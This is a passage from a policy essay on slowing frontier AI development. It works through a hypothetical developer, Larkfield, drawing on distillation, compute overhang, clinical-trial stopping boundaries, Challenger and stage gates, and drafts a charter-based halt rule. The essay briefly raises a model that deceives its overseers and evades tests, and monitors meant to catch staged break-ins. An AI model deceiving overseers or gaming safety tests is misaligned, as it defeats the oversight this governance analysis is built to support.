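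The evidence on dependence may also soon be out of date. Anthropic says early signs suggest its new defences have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways round them. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that those defences and tighter rules on renting chips abroad could widen the gap to nine months. If so, American companies would have more room to slow down. But an American slowdown would also hold Chinese developers back less, because they would already be working mostly on their own.

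Developers can also lose their lead if their models are stolen. Parrack argues that American developers are not on course to protect their models from a hostile state, so a stronger model might reach China soon after they built it. Slowing down while improving security could leave them further ahead in practice. Parrack adds that a steadier pace might avoid some of the accidents that forced OpenAI to stop work in 2026.

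The evidence suggests that the United States could reasonably adopt a limit lasting about a year on its own, provided it keeps its advantage in chips. It does not support a unilateral slowdown lasting many years. Lifland and Amodei disagree most about whether such a long slowdown is needed. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks very small, and he says little about international coordination in his November essay. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, and would therefore probably require an agreement with China.

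Even a large lead may not persuade officials to slow down. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, recalls asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. If the required lead is always larger than the present one, the country can never meet the condition for slowing down. One way to extend the lead is to speed up American AI development, including through recursive self-improvement, which the slowdown is meant to restrain.

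### Chips and ideas that pile up

A limit may also hold back progress that then happens all at once when the limit ends. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, this can happen only if the limit ends suddenly or companies evade it, and only if progress can return to roughly where it would have been without the limit.

Suppose Larkfield's last 18 months of development begin as a 19 per cent cap takes effect, and the government lifts the cap after a year. Larkfield's chips have quadrupled in the meantime. When it returns to a 64 per cent research share, its research compute rises 3.4-fold overnight and its research speed 1.8-fold. By Gan's equation, it is four and a half months behind schedule on that day but finishes only about two and a half months late. The final stretch, which is the most dangerous part, takes about eight and a half months instead of the ten and a half it would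 have taken without the cap.

Stored ideas could shorten it further, since engineers would keep thinking and might generate training data in advance. But the rebound would be slowed because Larkfield would have promised many of its chips to customers, and because some experiments take a fixed time however many chips are available.

The AI Futures Project expects the problem to be worse under an international agreement, because an agreement could keep far more compute out of capability work. It calls the accumulated chips "dry tinder". Plan A therefore includes what the group calls mutually assured compute destruction, which is meant to stop either side from racing ahead with its chips if the deal collapses.

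A gentler remedy is to avoid ending a pause suddenly. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* warns that a pause that begins and ends too early may add no time to the critical period, or may even shorten it. It proposes a hard cap on total research compute, a progressive tax below the cap and a separate limit on any single training run. Officials could raise the cap gradually as they learned more. In the example, Larkfield would then never get a 3.4-fold increase in a day.

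IFP proposes identifying the kinds of automated AI research that could cause severe harm, setting thresholds for them, and waiting until a company crosses one before moving chips and staff to other work. Like other danger thresholds, these depend on good tests. The AI Futures Project also warns that a government that plans to wait may change its mind, or may agree that companies have reached a milestone only after they have passed more dangerous ones.

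## Writing a rule that holds when people want to continue

A company that promises to stop later will have to keep the promise when a valuable model is half built and its staff want to finish it. Sponsors in medicine, spaceflight and product development have long faced the same pressure, and their records show which parts of a stopping rule tend to fail.

### Who stops a clinical trial

A drug company wants its trial to finish and succeed, and the doctors who run the trial often believe in the drug. Large trials therefore usually have an independent data and safety monitoring board. The University of Washington's *Interim Monitoring* (2023), a set of lecture slides, describes a board of three to nine outside experts, including doctors, one or two statisticians and an ethicist. They typically meet once or twice a year and see results that the study team does not. They can recommend stopping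 the trial if the treatment harms patients, if it clearly works, or if the trial is unlikely to produce a useful answer. The sponsor makes the final decision but almost always follows the board's advice.

Boards fix their boundaries in advance because early results fluctuate. A z-score is the difference between two groups of patients divided by its standard error (the typical size of chance variation). If a treatment does nothing, a single look at the data will give a z-score beyond 1.96 in either direction 5 per cent of the time. A board that looks five times, and stops the first time the score passes 1.96 in either direction, will wrongly find an effect 14.2 per cent of the time. With 20 looks, the figure is 24.8 per cent.

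*Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) simulates a trial of a treatment that has no effect. When each group has 143 patients, 45 do well in one group and 29 in the other, a large enough difference to pass the usual test for statistical significance. At the end of the trial the gap is still 16 patients, but the groups are so much larger that chance easily explains it.

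The O'Brien–Fleming boundary, published in 1979, deals with this by demanding far stronger evidence at the early looks. For five equally spaced looks, the z-score needed to stop at look i is

z = 4.562/√i

| Look | Share of data collected | z-score needed to stop | Chance of a score this extreme at that look if the treatment does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.562 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 40% | 3.226 | 0.12% |
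| 3 | 60% | 2.634 | 0.84% |
| 4 | 80% | 2.281 | 2.26% |
| 5 | 100% | 2.040 | 4.14% |

The chance of a false alarm over all five looks is 5 per cent. The alternative Pocock boundary uses the same score, 2.413, at every look. According to the University of Athens' *Sequential monitoring of clinical trials*, a trial using Pocock needs about 21 per cent more patients than a trial with a single look, while one using O'Brien–Fleming needs about 3 per cent more. *Data Monitoring in Clinical Trials* recounts that the board of the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial considered several boundaries and chose O'Brien–Fleming. In October 1981 the board recommended stopping the trial nine months early because the drug was saving lives.

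The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a closer parallel to AI, because almost everyone expected the drugs to help. Patients with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, so doctors assumed that drugs to suppress the irregular beats would save lives. Some thought it unethical to give anyone a placebo. The investigators proposed a test that looked only for benefit, but the board added a boundary for harm.

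In April 1989 the board saw that 48 patients had died suddenly or suffered a cardiac arrest, 35 of them in the same group. The z-score was −3.22, past the harm boundary of −2.97. The board then learned that this group was taking the drugs. It confirmed that nobody had mislabelled the pills and ended the use of two of the three drugs.

Seven months earlier the split had already been 19 to 3. The board had only just approved its plan for stopping boundaries and had chosen not to know which group was which. It decided not to stop the trial, whichever group was taking the drugs. According to the University of Washington slides, a board's preconceptions have more influence when it doesn't know which group is which, and this case supports that. Outside experts can share the assumptions of the people they oversee. When the trial continued with the third drug, the board made it easier to stop for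 harm than for benefit.

Larkfield should copy the O'Brien–Fleming practice of fixing the number of looks and the standard beforehand, because a developer can misuse repeated looks to avoid stopping, by retesting a model until it passes. If a dangerous model has a 10 per cent chance of passing a test by luck, five independent attempts give it a 41 per cent chance of passing at least once. To keep the total at 10 per cent, Larkfield would need a test that such a model passes only 2.1 per cent of the time. Larkfield should not copy the O'Brien–Fleming numbers, which protect a trial from stopping on thin early evidence. A developer that waited for a z-score of 4.562 before stopping would let a dangerous model go on training.

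### The night before Challenger

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, recommended against launching Challenger the next morning. Rubber O-rings sealed the boosters' joints, and cold made the rubber stiffer and slower to seal. On earlier flights, the O-rings had never been colder than 53°F (12°C), and the forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). Bob Lund, the vice president of engineering, told NASA on a conference call that Thiokol would not recommend launching below 53°F.

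Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, rejected the reasoning. His colleague George Hardy said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, couldn't quantify his concern when asked. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, kept objecting. Boisjoly told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that a senior executive, Jerry Mason, then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers, including Lund, approved the launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

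Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and he realised only days later that the roles had switched. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out how hard this was to prove. Five of the joints held even on the day of the accident, so an engineer who predicted that every joint would fail would have been wrong.

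NASA already had a written rule that might have helped. After a primary O-ring failed on a 1985 flight, Mulloy placed a formal constraint on later launches, then waived it for six flights in a row. The senior managers who approved launches knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers. Mulloy testified that he had told everyone about the O-rings, but the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found no mention of them in the readiness reviews for Challenger. The constraint had a clear trigger, but Mulloy, who was responsible for getting the boosters ready, could waive it without anyone senior enough to object knowing about it.

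The engineers' case looks stronger in hindsight than it did that night. Hot gas had also leaked past a seal on a launch at 75°F, so the link with temperature was uncertain. Mason testified that NASA's remarks had made little difference to his own thinking. But when the evidence is uncertain, the burden of proof largely decides the outcome. Reversing the usual burden turned Thiokol's lack of data below 53°F from a reason to wait into a reason to launch.

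### Do stage gates end projects?

Many companies divide product development into stages separated by gates, which are meetings where managers decide whether to fund and staff a project's next stage. Robert Cooper created the best-known version, Stage-Gate, in the 1980s. At each gate, managers can approve the project, kill it, put it on hold or send it back for more work. A gate should therefore work as a stopping rule, with written criteria and named people who decide.

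In practice, many gates don't stop anything. *Best Practices in the Idea-to-Launch Process and Its Governance* (Cooper and Edgett, 2012) surveyed 211 businesses and found that in about half of them, gate meetings served mainly as project updates and did not produce decisions. About 85 per cent of the best performers had specific criteria for continuing or killing a project, compared with about a quarter of the worst. This is weak evidence that such criteria help, because there were only about 27 best performers, the businesses rated their own performance, and Cooper and Edgett ran a firm that sells Stage-Gate.

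In a separate article on overloaded development pipelines, Cooper writes that managers rarely kill projects, because projects gain momentum from company politics, money already spent and enthusiasm. He proposes two remedies that would suit an AI developer. One is a list of "red flags", such as a technical failure, that oblige the project leader to alert senior managers at once. Those managers can then call an emergency gate. The other is to commit people and money only at a gate. If Larkfield followed that practice, no team could reserve chips for Heron 5 until the project had passed its gate, so fewer plans would depend on its approval.

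Cooper has since moved towards letting projects through. In *New Product Governance in a Time-Compressed World*, Cooper and Zhao (2026) want managers to ask whether there is a good reason not to go ahead and, if there isn't, to give conditional approval. They point out that only 30 per cent of the projects that companies approve for development succeed in the market, so managers evidently predict badly, and that AI has made it cheap to build and test products. This is sensible advice for a kitchen appliance, because customers will soon expose a mistake and the company can withdraw the product. But it also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to stop, as it was for Lund in 1986. A developer that sent its models through ordinary product gates could adopt that default without discussing it, and Heron 5, with $20 billion in expected earnings, would pass any commercial test.

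### Automatic halts and the burden of proof

If a test result halts training automatically, nobody has to persuade a chief executive first. Ciolino and colleagues think that in clinical trials, stopping boundaries should guide a monitoring board without binding it, because the board can weigh evidence that a single number leaves out. Their objection also applies to AI, since a faulty test could halt training of a harmless model. Managers who fear false alarms may also set the trigger so high that it never takes effect.

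Larkfield can limit the damage by making the halt automatic and having people decide whether to cancel it. It pays $3 billion a month for computing power, or about $100 million a day. If an independent panel needs three days to recognise a false alarm, the mistake wastes at most $300 million. A halt that comes three days late could do far more harm, some of which might be permanent. Stopping training first also gives those who want to continue a reason to produce evidence quickly, because any delay keeps training stopped.

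Putting the burden of proof on the people who want to continue is harder to get right. Doubtful results then lead to a halt, which is what Thiokol's engineers needed. But nobody yet knows how to prove that a very capable model is safe, so a rule that demands such proof could stop work for good or push people to accept a weak argument. Larkfield would do better to require specific demonstrations, such as showing that a skilled team cannot steal the model. These would not establish that Heron is safe in general, but those people would know what they had to do.

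### Who decides, and who pays them

Suppose Larkfield's chief safety officer holds $20 million in its shares and expects a halt to lower the price by 15 per cent. Ordering the halt would cost her $3 million. She might still order it, but employees and regulators would have reason to question every borderline case she let through. Executives who approved a training run are also poorly placed to judge it, because people tend to persist with their own failing decisions, a pattern psychologists call escalation of commitment.

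An outside panel on a fixed fee avoids this conflict, but its members know less than the staff and depend on them for information. They lose nothing from a halt, so they may be too cautious. A member who hopes for reappointment may also try to please whoever makes the appointments, which a single long term prevents. The panel also needs to hear directly from employees, because the people who approved Challenger's launch never heard from Boisjoly.

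Requiring independence also narrows the choice of members. Many people who understand frontier models own shares in the companies that make them, and some would decline the job if they had to sell. Larkfield could let new members place their shares in a blind trust, but a member who had put Larkfield shares into it would still know roughly how much money a halt would cost them. Larkfield would do better to require a sale and pay members a generous fee.

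### Restarting, and changing the rule

Larkfield should write the test for resuming work before anyone knows which model it will delay. OpenAI had to specify its safeguards for Critical models while Astra was partly on hold, so every requirement it added could postpone a valuable product. But the drafters cannot foresee every danger, and a test written for hacking may be useless against a model that deceives its overseers. The panel should therefore be able to add requirements during a halt but not remove any. Staff could also train a model to pass a test they have seen, so Larkfield should publish the standard and keep the test items secret.

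Requiring advance public notice of changes makes it awkward to loosen a rule just before it would apply. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before first using it, and a six-month notice period would have given outsiders time to object. Notice can't prevent a bad change, because a determined company can announce it and wait. It also delays correcting real mistakes. Larkfield can reduce that problem by making stricter rules effective immediately and delaying only looser ones. It should treat a waiver as a change, since the shuttle's launch constraint formally stayed in force while six waivers in a row let launches proceed.

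### Promises that bind once rivals join

Suppose Larkfield and Corvane would both gain if both halted, but either would lose by halting alone. Larkfield risks that loss if it promises to halt unconditionally, but it can instead promise to halt once Corvane has made the same promise. If Corvane refuses, Larkfield carries on as before, so Larkfield loses nothing by offering and Corvane gains nothing by refusing. Both therefore have a reason to sign, provided each can check whether the other has stopped.

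A promise to stop that takes effect once a rival signs is safer than a relative criterion such as "we will stop when we are safely ahead", because the stopping point does not move after the rival signs. A signature is also public, whereas Anthropic has to judge for itself whether its competitors meet the conditions in its current policy.

The promise may never take effect if Larkfield names too many rivals. If it names five, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of signing, the chance that all five sign is only 33 per cent. Requiring only four signatures raises the chance to 74 per cent, although the fifth rival could then race ahead. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it, and several never have. The Montreal Protocol, which restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, needed only eleven ratifications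 from countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of those chemicals. It took effect in under a year and a half.

Competition law is another obstacle. Rivals that agree to hold back their products may be breaking it, so they would probably want a government's approval first. Larkfield could also make an empty promise by naming a rival that it knows will refuse, so a conditional promise should supplement a rule that binds Larkfield whatever anyone else does.

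### A complete rule for Larkfield

Larkfield keeps its three-monthly tests and its 19-hour trigger for break-ins, set well below the 40 hours (of a skilled person's time) at which its experts think power networks would be in danger. Its board adopts this rule:

1. Trigger: an outside laboratory measures the longest break-in that the newest Heron model completes half the time. The rule takes effect if the result is 19 hours or more, or if the laboratory cannot rule that out.
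2. Halt: within 24 hours, the head of infrastructure stops all training of Heron models, including reinforcement learning, and blocks staff from using the tested model in capability research. This requires nobody's approval. The panel described in clause 3 may cancel the halt only if it finds that the laboratory made an error.
3. Decision-maker: a panel of three outsiders decides when work resumes. Each serves one six-year term for a fixed fee and owns no shares in any AI developer or its suppliers. Any employee may speak to the panel in private.
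4. Chips: during a halt, Larkfield may use its chips to serve customers with models already on sale and to do the work that clause 5 requires.
5. Resumption: work resumes when all three panel members agree that an outside team has tried for 30 days to steal the model and failed, and that Larkfield's monitors have caught at least 99 of 100 staged break-ins. Larkfield may attempt these tests twice in any six months. The panel may add tests, and it publishes the next trigger before work resumes. No date ends the halt.
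6. Changes: the board may tighten the rule at once. Any loosening, including a waiver, takes effect 180 days after public notice and never during a halt.
7. Rivals: if Corvane and two other named developers adopt the same rule and use the same laboratory, the trigger for all four falls to 10 hours. If one of them leaves or breaks the rule, the trigger returns to 19 hours after 90 days.
8. Check: an embedded evaluator inspects the data centres' job records every week and publishes whether the halt is in force.

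### Three tests of the rule

On 13 May the laboratory reports a result of 22 hours for a copy of Heron 5 that it received on 1 April. The original has trained for six more weeks and could now manage about 28 hours, which is still below the danger level. The head of infrastructure stops the training on 14 May. The manager of the reinforcement learning team complains that the test was unfair, and he may be right. The panel hears his complaint while the chips are used for other work.

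The tests in clause 5 take six weeks to prepare and run. Larkfield's computing power costs $100 million a day, so the company would waste $4.2 billion if every chip stood idle for that time. If 40 per cent of its chips already serve customers, and Larkfield can sell half of the remaining capacity to waiting customers, about $1.3 billion of computing power goes unused. Larkfield also loses whatever it would have earned from having Heron 5 six weeks sooner.

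In the third week, Corvane launches a model that can complete 30-hour break-ins. Corvane never adopted the rule, so clause 7 is not in force, and no other clause refers to what rivals have. Larkfield's chief executive asks the panel to take the launch into account, but it can't, because clause 5 concerns only Larkfield's own safeguards. Larkfield begins to lose customers, and it could lose its place at the frontier if it keeps failing the tests. The rule would hold even if Corvane had signed and then broken its promise, because the trigger would eventually go back up from 10 hours to 19, and Heron 5, at 22 hours, would still be over it.

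Then an investor who owns 8 per cent of Larkfield writes to the directors about the unused computing power. Her lawyers have noticed that the board adopted the rule by an ordinary vote and can repeal it the same way, including clause 6, which bans changes during a halt. The directors could delete that clause first and then waive the rest of the rule without breaking any promise that a court would enforce on the public's behalf.

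Clause 6 therefore fails first. Clause 3 would probably fail next, because a board that appoints and pays the panel can fill a vacancy with someone friendlier or stop paying the fees.

Larkfield can repair both clauses by giving someone outside the board a veto. It can write the rule into its charter, the founding document that limits what directors may do, and issue the panel a single share that earns no money but carries a vote on any change to the rule. Anthropic's founders already hold half the votes in their company through a single share, so investors know the device. An outside body such as a national academy of sciences can appoint the panel, and Larkfield can pay all six years' fees in advance. The new clause would read:

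6. Changes: this rule is part of the company's charter and covers every company that Larkfield controls or to which it transfers its models, research staff or chips. The board may tighten the rule at once. Any loosening, waiver or change to the panel's powers, appointment or pay requires the consent of all three panel members. It takes effect 180 days after public notice and never during a halt.

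The words about other companies are necessary because the investor might next suggest moving the Heron team to a new firm that the charter does not bind. A firm that received the models would have to accept the same rule as a condition of the transfer. Larkfield should also make the change early, since amending a charter normally requires a shareholder vote, which will be much harder to win when a valuable model is at stake.

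Under the new clause, the investor can sell her shares or campaign for new directors, but the same charter would bind them. However, three people could now hold up a company that spends $36 billion a year on computing power, perhaps through stubbornness or a misunderstanding. The charter should therefore let a court remove a panel member for misconduct or incapacity, but not for refusing to end a halt.
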